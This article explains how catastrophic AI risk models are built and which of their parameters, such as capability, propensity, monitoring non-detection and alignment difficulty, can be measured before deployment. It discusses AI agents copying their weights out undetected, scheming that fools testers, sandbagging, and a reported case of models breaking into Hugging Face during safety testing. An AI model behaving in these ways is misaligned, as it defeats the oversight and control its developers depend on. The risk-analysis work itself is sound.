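# Which parameters of catastrophic AI risk models can be measured before deployment

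## What is a parameter in a model of catastrophic AI risk?

A model of catastrophic AI risk describes explicitly how an AI system could cause a disaster, and calculates the disaster's probability or severity from a set of input quantities. Each of these inputs is a parameter. It may be a probability, a rate, or an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. Some models are a chain of four or five probabilities, and others are computer simulations with dozens of inputs. This kind of modeling comes from engineering, where analysts have estimated the odds of reactor and spacecraft failures for half a century. Analysts have only recently applied it to AI, mostly to general-purpose systems such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

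Suppose a company has built an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer, and someone wants to estimate the chance that the agent will cause irreversible harm within a year. In their risk model, four things must all happen. The agent must be able to copy its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) to a server outside the company. It must do so without anyone asking. The company's monitoring must miss the copying, and the escaped copy must then cause irreversible harm.

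| Parameter | Question | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Can the agent copy itself out if it tries? | 0.5 |
| Unprompted use | If it can, will it do so within the year? | 0.02 |
| Non-detection | If it does, will the monitoring miss it? | 0.2 |
| Irreversible harm | If the monitoring misses it, will harm follow that nobody can reverse? | 0.1 |

Multiplying the four gives 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. This is valid only because each value after the top one is conditional on the rows above it. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the rule for two events as p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A), and a longer chain repeats it at every step. Suppose the company took its 0.2 for non-detection from tests on older agents, which were not capable enough to copy themselves anywhere. An agent skilled enough to escape is probably also better at hiding.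 If the correct conditional value is 0.8, the risk is four times higher, at 1 in 1,250. Paté-Cornell warns that treating dependent failures as independent can badly understate the danger, for example when an earthquake shakes every component of a building at once. An AI agent's ability to recognise tests could have a similar effect, since it might distort the measured values for both unprompted use and non-detection.

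Because the rows are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one of them changes the answer tenfold, however carefully the other three are measured. Published models have more steps (the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument has six premises), but the arithmetic is the same.

### Loss of control, capability and propensity

The disaster in the example is a loss of control, meaning that an AI system operates outside effective human control and control is very hard or impossible to regain. This definition is close to the one in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Other papers define the term differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counts it as loss of control when developers can no longer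 reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) classifies scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop, and distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

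These differences change the estimate. On the wording of Uuk and colleagues, the invented company has arguably lost control as soon as its agent copies itself out unprompted, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 in 100. The strict degree of loss of control lies beyond the last row of the table, so its probability is less than 1 in 5,000. Two analysts could therefore agree on every parameter and still publish figures that differ by a factor of fifty or more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes in its definition a route that the example leaves out, in which people passively cede control to AI systems without any escape or hostile act. A model of that route would need quite different parameters.

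The top row of the table is a capability, which is what a system can do when it tries or when testers make it try. The row below it is a propensity, which is how often a system does something of its own accord in a stated range of situations. The range has to be stated because the rate can differ between, say, routine coding and a conversation in which someone threatens to shut the system down. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a model that knows how to teach someone to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

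A system can have high capability and low propensity, or the reverse. For example, testers might order an agent to copy itself out of a sealed practice network twenty times, and it succeeds in eighteen. They then give it 1,000 ordinary programming jobs in which the same route is open, and it never takes it. Its capability is high, and its propensity looks low in that range of situations. A weaker agent might try the route in 300 of the 1,000 jobs and fail every time. Neither agent gets out during the ordinary jobs, but the weaker agent's developer should worry about what will happen when the next version is more skilled. Something like this second pattern appears in laboratories. According to Bengio and colleagues, when current models show behaviour that could undermine control, they typically fail in basic ways or someone detects them.

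Capabilities and propensities need different measuring scales. In the usual statistics of testing, which AI researchers adopted from educational exams, higher ability always raises the chance of success on a given item. With a propensity such as caution, either too much or too little can spoil a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore models success as likely when a propensity falls inside an "ideal band", with the odds dropping on either side. In trials on six families of language models, capability and propensity measurements together predicted behaviour better than capability measurements alone.

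Neither quantity covers the parameters in the lower half of the table. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to act on it. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it is allowed to do. Testing the model alone can't establish the chance that monitoring misses an escape, which depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the agent, or the chance of irreversible harm, which depends on the state of the outside world.

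### Four grades of knowledge

Paté-Cornell sorts the evidence for a risk analysis by source: operating records, data on similar equipment elsewhere, tests, models and expert opinion. For AI risk, it is more useful to sort evidence by how directly it bears on the parameter. The evidence may be a direct measurement, an inference from a proxy, an extrapolation from a trend, or an expert judgment.

Direct measurement means measuring the same quantity that the risk model uses. Capability comes closest to allowing this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both since superseded, tasks that a self-copying system would have to complete. Bengio and colleagues report that the models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and less evenly on the others. The pass rates are measurements, but whether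 a model could escape from a real company has to be inferred from them.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. A company cannot count the real escapes its monitoring has missed, but it can have staff plant 100 fake attempts and count how many go unnoticed. The more realistic the fakes, the more informative the result. Many safety tests use a more doubtful proxy, a questionnaire that describes a situation to a language model and asks what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that these questionnaires lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the property they claim to measure. In their example, a questionnaire states in a few lines that the model's weights are due for retirement and asks whether it would copy itself. A working agent would come across the same fact in one email, among lunch plans, a fire-safety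 policy and a file listing, and it would have tools to act with instead of a yes-or-no question to answer. The two authors concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

Estimating a parameter for a system that does not exist yet requires extrapolation. A common measure to extrapolate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Bengio and colleagues give an average doubling time of seven months since 2019. METR, which maintains the series, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in its January 2026 update. Over one year, the slower rate would multiply the time horizon by about three and the faster one by about seventeen. Both rates are based on measured data, but choosing which one to project is a judgement.

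The parameter in the bottom row of the table can only be estimated by judgement, because nobody has data on how often an escaped AI system causes irreversible harm. Experts disagree unusually widely about loss of control as a whole. Bengio and colleagues describe some who find human extinction plausible and others who think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. Paté-Cornell advises using experts only for the parts of an analysis where they have true experience, and no one has such experience with this parameter.

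A single parameter often combines inputs of different grades, as when an expert takes a test score and adjusts it for a future model. The grade of the final product is no better than that of its weakest input. If three rows of the table come from careful experiments and the last is a guess, then the result of 1 in 5,000 is also a guess, even though it looks precise.

### What counts as "before deployment"

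Deployment means putting a system to use, either externally, by releasing it to users, or internally, which Apollo Research (2025) defines as making it available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The distinction used to matter little, but companies now use their strongest models for their own code and research well before anyone outside has access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports how long some models were available internally before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. Even then, only a small set of cybersecurity partners received it.

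An internal model may have more opportunity to do damage than a public one because it can have access to training infrastructure, safety-testing pipelines and model weights, and outsiders do not examine it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before release does nothing to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use. A test that ends a week before public release may come months too late for these risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to describe how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), there is still no standard procedure for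 reporting on internal models.

Testing earlier still leaves some exposure. Testers cannot find out whether an agent will break out of a network without giving it a network, tools and some credentials, so the test is itself a small deployment. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Sealing the test more tightly lowers that danger but makes the test less realistic, which weakens its external validity, or how well its results hold outside the test. Uuk and colleagues think that high external validity may be impossible to achieve for anyone who studies the most dangerous properties responsibly.

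### Why estimates have to come first

With most technologies, regulators can wait for some of the evidence, as when they count road accidents, find the faulty part and order a recall. They may not be able to do this with severe loss of control over AI. Uuk and colleagues point out that the worst incidents after deployment may be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from, so monitoring systems in use is necessary but not sufficient. Because a count of such events might come too late to be useful, the risk has to be estimated beforehand, from parts of the event that people can study safely.

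Nuclear engineers faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s. The US government wanted to know the risk of a major reactor accident, but none of the roughly 50 commercial plants then running had released significant radioactivity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, says the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured". Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, wondered whether anyone should attempt this before knowing how, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study team broke the accident into sequences of failures. In one sequence, a reactor loses its normal cooling water, its emergency cooling then fails, and the core melts. Engineers had failure data for many of the components involved, which they could use to estimate the probability of a sequence that had never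 occurred.

The study put the yearly chance of death from a reactor accident, for a person living near a plant, at 1 in 5 billion, and gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the agency's own historian, Tom Wellock, an outside committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticized the summary for reassuring readers while ignoring the uncertainty. The agency disavowed that summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor through a small loss of coolant combined with operator error, both of which WASH-1400 had named as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. One accident could not show whether the probabilities were right, but it did show that writing down the chain of events had directed attention to the right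 links. Quantified risk assessment gradually returned to nuclear regulation afterwards.

AI developers can borrow the chain more easily than the data. The first power reactors used pumps and valves that already had an operating history, and the US Navy's submarine reactors offered experience with similar equipment. A neural network cannot be divided into components with known failure rates, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) stress in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, and it may fail in ways that no engineer has put in the diagram. The paper recommends estimating in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of single probabilities. For the invented agent, that would mean reporting a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and even that band may be too narrow because the bottom row contains a guess.

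## Which parameters do the main risk models use, and which of them drive the result?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the same arithmetic as the invented company's table to estimate the probability of a far larger disaster, in which AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them.

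| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
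| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% in a note that gives only the new total. Part of the increase may come from premise 5, which he told one critic he was thinking of revising. If he changed only that premise, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78% to bring the total to 10%.

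All six numbers are judgements, and he explains most of them. The missing 20% on incentives covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools, with no overall planning, will do the work instead. On alignment difficulty, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he is much less sure how hard it is to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. He puts premise 4 at only 65% because he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. A trillion dollars is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so premise 5 requires a further large escalation. He says he has not thought much about premise 6.

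Carlsmith also treats the result as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, for example, or build one out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Which premise moves the total?

Every factor has an elasticity of exactly 1, as in the invented company's table, so a premise's place in the chain doesn't affect how much it matters. The premises that matter most are those whose plausible values span the largest ratio.

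In Carlsmith's model, raising alignment difficulty alone from 40% to 95% lifts the total from about 5% to about 12%. Disempowerment also starts at 40%, so the same change to it has the same effect. Raising timelines from 65% to 95% brings the total to only 7.5%, and premise 6 has almost no room to rise. Even setting the first two premises to 100%, so that APS systems are certain to be possible and people are certain to want to build them, would bring the total to just under 10%.

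Lowering a probability has no such limit, since it can be a hundred or a thousand times smaller than 40%. When Carlsmith used low-end and then high-end values for all six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate alone varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their probabilities. Their totals ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI. Ten of the reviewers gave plain numbers for at least five of the six premises. The table shows how far those ten differed on each premise, first with all their answers and then without the highest and lowest. For the last column, one premise at a time varies across the narrower range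 while the other five keep Carlsmith's values.

| Premise | Carlsmith | All ten reviewers | Without the highest and lowest | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10–90% | 25–77% | 2.0–6.1% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 50–90% | 3.2–5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1–80% | 15–75% | 1.9–9.6% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10–95% | 30–90% | 2.4–7.1% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5–95% | 20–90% | 2.6–11.6% |
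| Catastrophe (nine answers) | 95% | 50–98% | 70–98% | 3.8–5.3% |

Across all reviewers, answers differ by a factor of 800 on alignment difficulty and 190 on disempowerment, mostly because of Thorstad, who put them at 0.1% and 0.5%. He wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity could lose power permanently. Without him, the reviewers disagree most about high-impact failures and timelines, and in each case a single low answer widens the range.

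The narrower range is a fairer guide. Within it, the answers differ by a factor of 5 on alignment difficulty, 4.5 on disempowerment, about 3 on timelines and high-impact failures, and less than 2 on the other two parameters. So alignment difficulty and disempowerment drive the result, though ten reviewers chosen by one foundation are a small and unrepresentative sample.

People can agree on the total risk while disagreeing widely about the parameters behind it. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but he thought that if people built misaligned ones, trillion-dollar failures were 95% likely. The engineer put feasibility by 2070 at 90% and high-impact failures at 10%, expecting earlier accidents to prompt people to fix the problem. A sudden jump in AI capability should therefore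 raise Wallace's estimate considerably but barely change the engineer's.

### Does a long chain make the risk look too small?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% depends a lot on the number of steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%, and that n such steps give an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. Six steps would give about 1.5% and three would give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's total lies between the two.

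Soares accepts multiplying conditional probabilities, but he argues that people do not condition fully on the earlier steps. Suppose two steps towards disaster both depend on whether governments are competent. Each step has a 10% chance if they are and a 90% chance if they are not, and the two cases are considered equally likely. Someone who gives each step 50% and multiplies gets 25%. But if the first step happens, governments are probably incompetent, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. The correct probability of both steps is therefore 50% × 82%, or 41%.

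Soares gave the premises in a three-premise version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then quickly guessed probabilities for all six premises and got 69%. He took this as a sign that the longer chain had lowered his estimate too. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 65% as his overall estimate, although his probabilities for the six premises multiply to only 44%.

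Soares also objects to treating catastrophe as the outcome that requires every condition to hold. Carlsmith's catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares offers a reversed argument, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community handles it competently. Moderate-looking probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. He does not endorse those values, but uses them to show that the same modest uncertainty can produce a low or high risk estimate, depending on which outcome requires all the conditions.

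Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report and put the risk at 30%, had a related worry that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to ask how likely a particular system is to disempower humanity. Lifland would rather they ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no developer deploys such a system. The difference is large when there are many developers. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%.

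Carlsmith anticipated some of this. His report warns against treating linked premises as unrelated, and an appendix reworks the argument with three premises, to which he assigns probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that his estimate avoided the fallacy, because he admits he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Giving the short and long versions to separate groups of forecasters would be a better test.

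He replied to Soares that some claims do require many things to happen. Anyone estimating the chance of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, should multiply probabilities. An argument should have as many steps as its subject requires, and if one underlying cause connects several of them, that cause should become a premise itself. He also doubts that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since humanity might get through with less than 20 years' warning. He told Lifland that focusing on reaching a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people misuse AI systems that work as intended. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity.

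Soares is right about the direction of the error when the premises share a cause, and several of Carlsmith's plausibly do. If governments and companies ignore a trillion-dollar accident, they are probably also bad at stopping the next one. In the exchange, Carlsmith names general incompetence and a very fast rise in AI capability as possible common causes. The size of the correction depends on how strongly the premises are linked, which is in effect a seventh parameter that nobody has measured and that does not appear in the table.

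### Models that are not a single chain

Some risk models cover other kinds of harm or other mechanisms, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or the feedback from AI to AI research. Others keep Carlsmith's subject but change the structure. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use in nuclear safety to work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Their model, ASI-PATH, starts from an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and can dominate the world.

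This ends in catastrophe only if six conditions all hold: self-improvement of this kind is possible, someone builds the first AI capable of it, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them. These conditions form a chain like Carlsmith's, but below them the tree branches into alternatives. For instance, the first self-improving AI could be a new design or an emulation of a whole human brain. A mistaken theory, a coding error or sabotage would each be enough to make an attempt to give it safe goals fail.

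When any one of several causes is enough to produce a failure, the most probable cause affects the total risk most, unlike in a chain of required steps. Suppose a failure has two independent causes, with probabilities of 30% and 1%. Together they give a 30.7% chance of failure. Doubling the smaller probability raises this to 31.4%, while doubling the larger one raises it to 60.4%. It can therefore make sense to leave an improbable cause unmeasured, however uncertain its probability is.

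Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safeguard that designers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, including safe goals and goals that stay stable as it changes. They could not decide whether one working safeguard is enough to prevent danger or whether the AI needs all four, so they marked that point in their diagram "AND/OR?". If each safeguard had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of danger would be 6% when one working safeguard is enough and 94% when all four are needed. Better estimates of the four failure rates would do little to settle that difference.

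The ASI-PATH paper does not assign probabilities to its model. It describes many of the parameters as highly uncertain and leaves rigorous quantification to later work, since this would take a great deal of research beyond the paper's scope. It presents the diagram as useful in the meantime for identifying which early events to watch for and where someone could intervene. Omitting probabilities was defensible in 2016, when there was very little to test, but without them ASI-PATH cannot be used to determine which of its branches matters most.

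A third approach keeps Carlsmith's premises but replaces each single number with a range. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive model that runs in a browser and lets users enter their own probabilities. The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise, then repeatedly draw one value from each of the six distributions and multiply them. Users can then choose how much weight to give this result relative to broader considerations, such as the record of past technologies or the fate of species that met a more intelligent one.

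The model gives a median of 9.15% among the reviewers. This is close to the product of the ten reviewers' median answers to the six premises, but well above the median of their own totals, which is under 3%. With the fitted distributions, the model puts half of the opinions below 1% and about a tenth above 15%. One could therefore defend quite different single figures for "what the experts think" from the same data.

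If the user starts from Carlsmith's values and adds more and more uncertainty to each premise, the median estimate of total risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the average barely moves. The two-step example shows why. Suppose this time that the two steps have separate causes, and that each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, independently of the other. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their average is 25%, the same as for two steps at exactly 50%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues that decision-makers should use the average, and that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion.

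That holds only if the premises vary independently. For two uncertain quantities x and y, the average of the product is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where the last term, the covariance, is positive if the two tend to be high together. In the example with a shared cause, it is what raises 25% to 41%. The interactive model leaves this term out, and its documentation says the true value is probably not zero. So it has a good deal to say about how uncertain each premise is, and nothing about the shared causes that Soares thinks Carlsmith has underestimated.

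### Which parameters are worth measuring?

Most of these parameters are too broad to test as they stand. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) therefore restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of related claims that evidence can support or undermine. One of these claims, which a tester can check, is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. The table below sorts the parameters by the best evidence that someone could gather on them now, not by how the original numbers were produced.

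| Grade | Parameter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Present systems' skill at tasks that bring power, such as hacking (part of premises 1 and 5) | Success rates in tests |
| Direct measurement | Spread of expert opinion (interactive model) | Reviewers' published answers, which measure opinion and not the risk itself |
| Proxy | Strategic awareness (part of premise 1) | Whether a model can tell a test from real use |
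| Proxy | Incentives (premise 2) | What companies already build and buy |
| Proxy | Alignment difficulty (premise 3); failure to make goals safe (ASI-PATH) | How often present models misbehave in tests |
| Proxy | Failure of containment (ASI-PATH) | Present models' attempts to break out of sealed environments |
| Extrapolation | Timelines (premise 1); creation of a self-improving AI (ASI-PATH) | Trends in capability |
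| Judgement | High-impact failures (premise 4) | Responses to accidents in other industries |
| Judgement | Disempowerment (premise 5); failure of deterrence (ASI-PATH) | Arguments and analogies |
| Judgement | Catastrophe (premise 6) | Partly a question of values |
| Judgement | How the causes combine (ASI-PATH); links between premises | Arguments about common causes |

A parameter is worth measuring if people are uncertain about it, the total is sensitive to it, and a feasible test could change their minds. Premise 6 meets none of these conditions. Disempowerment easily meets the first two but not the third, since nobody can run the experiment. Timelines are easier to study, and the rapid growth in time horizons since Carlsmith wrote is a reason to raise his 65% estimate. But even raising it to 100% would only multiply his total by about one and a half, to 7.9%.

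Alignment difficulty is the best candidate for measurement before deployment. It is one of the two premises that drive the result, and experiments on present models have some bearing on it. How far good test results should lower the risk estimate depends on how often the tests would miss a real problem. Suppose, as a simplification, that premise 3 is a yes-or-no question and that a test programme would reveal the problem half of the time if it existed, with no false alarms. Bad results would raise the premise from 40% to 100% and Carlsmith's total from about 5% to 12.8%. Good results would lower the premise to 25% and the total to 3.2%. Now suppose that the systems are good at scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend while appearing to comply, and that the programme would reveal the problem only a tenth of the time. Bad results would still raise the total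 to 12.8%, but good results would lower it only to 4.8%. Someone therefore also has to estimate how likely the tests are to catch a system that is hiding something.

Carlsmith thought in 2021 that ordinary testing would expose many alignment problems before deployment unless a system deceived its testers. He considered such deception possible but fairly specific, because the system would have to care about being deployed, stand to gain from it and escape notice. His 40% estimate already includes a guess about how often such deception happens, so experiments on deception could raise or lower it.

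Testers can also measure parts of some premises that they can't measure as a whole. Carlsmith lists ways a system might turn a foothold into lasting power, including hacking, acting in secret, acquiring computing power and money, and persuading people to help. Several of these are capabilities, and a system that does badly at all of them, after a serious effort to bring out its best performance, is much less likely to disempower anyone. High scores are less informative. For hacking, Carlsmith points out that an attack's success depends on the defences of its time, which a test of the model alone doesn't include.

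Better measurements may not resolve disagreement about the risk. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and AI safety researchers agreed on many quantitative predictions about future AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. This seems to be partly because the superforecasters generally distrusted long, abstract arguments about unprecedented events. A test result that both groups had already predicted would not change either group's estimate, so a test can narrow the gap only if the groups expect different results.

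## Can dangerous capabilities be measured before release, and turned into probabilities?

In a capability test, testers give a model a task, some tools and a limit on time or computing, and check the result. They usually group tasks into a benchmark, a fixed set that lets them compare models. Cybench, for example, contains about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text, so a program can check its answer.

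A success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails may still succeed if someone else writes better instructions, connects it to better software or lets it try more often. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. A score earned without cheating is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do on the same tasks. Testers call their effort to raise this score "capability elicitation".

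A benchmark score can overstate what the model could do to a real company, because the test leaves out the company's defences and the model may have seen the answers in training.

### How far can a score rise with more effort?

The UK AI Security Institute measured part of this gap in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) by giving AI agents a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. Letting each agent use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Using more tokens takes money but no particular skill, so an attacker with a larger budget than the testers could get further with the same model.

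Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent would need to pass each one about 96% of the time to do that well. However, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders responding to the intrusion.

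A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could detect this. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Studying the models' answers did not work because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Extra training worked better, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. It is also uncertain whether a model that began sandbagging without being trained to would respond the same way.

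One hidden ability can distort many parameters of a risk model at once. Suppose an attack has five steps, and tests suggest that an AI-assisted attacker would succeed at each one 50% of the time, giving the whole attack about a 3% chance of success. If the true rate is 70% per step but poor elicitation hid it, the attack's chance of success is about 17%, more than five times as high. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) expect the probability of under-elicitation to outweigh every other parameter once a risk model includes it. Their models leave it out and assume the test results are accurate.

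### How long a task can a model complete?

METR calculates its time horizon by comparing AI systems with people. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records or estimates how long each task takes them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%.

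Fitting the curve reliably requires tasks that the model often fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take eight hours, and a model succeeds on 80% of the four-hour tasks and 12 of the 20 eight-hour tasks. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about 11 hours, which is the model's estimated time horizon. With 14 successes on the eight-hour tasks, the estimate would be 24 hours, and with 15 it would be 113 hours, about ten times the original estimate.

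METR has this problem with the newest models. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and it considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it published three values, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, and did not regard them as robust. Two people using the time horizon as an input to a risk model could therefore justify values that differ by a factor of about 24 for the same system.

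Writing longer tasks would help, but it is slow and expensive. To time a task that lasts a month, METR would have to pay a skilled person to work on it for a month, and preferably several people, since their speeds differ. New models come out faster than that. For now, the time horizon can show that a model is past a certain level, but it gives much less information about how far past.

### Does a model help a person do something dangerous?

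Many risk models require an estimate of how much an AI system improves a person's chance of success, which researchers call uplift. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial in which one group gets the AI and another does not.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus in a laboratory. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the core sequence of tasks. This was 5.2% (roughly four people) in the group with language models and 6.6% (roughly five people) in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

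The models may still have helped, because with about nine completions in the whole trial, even a doubling of the success rate could easily have gone unnoticed. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

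The trial still measures how well people do hands-on laboratory work, which no benchmark does. Language models already scored well on written biology tests, and the trial suggests that those scores overstate how much the models help beginners in a laboratory. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and the results can't be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026. By the time a company has recruited volunteers, run a trial and analysed the results, the model being tested may be out of date.

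### From a test score to yearly damage

Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, propose a way to get from cheap benchmark scores to an estimate of harm. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into parameters.
3. Estimate every parameter for a world without AI.
4. Choose a benchmark that is relevant to each parameter.
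5. Ask experts how the parameter would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of total harm.

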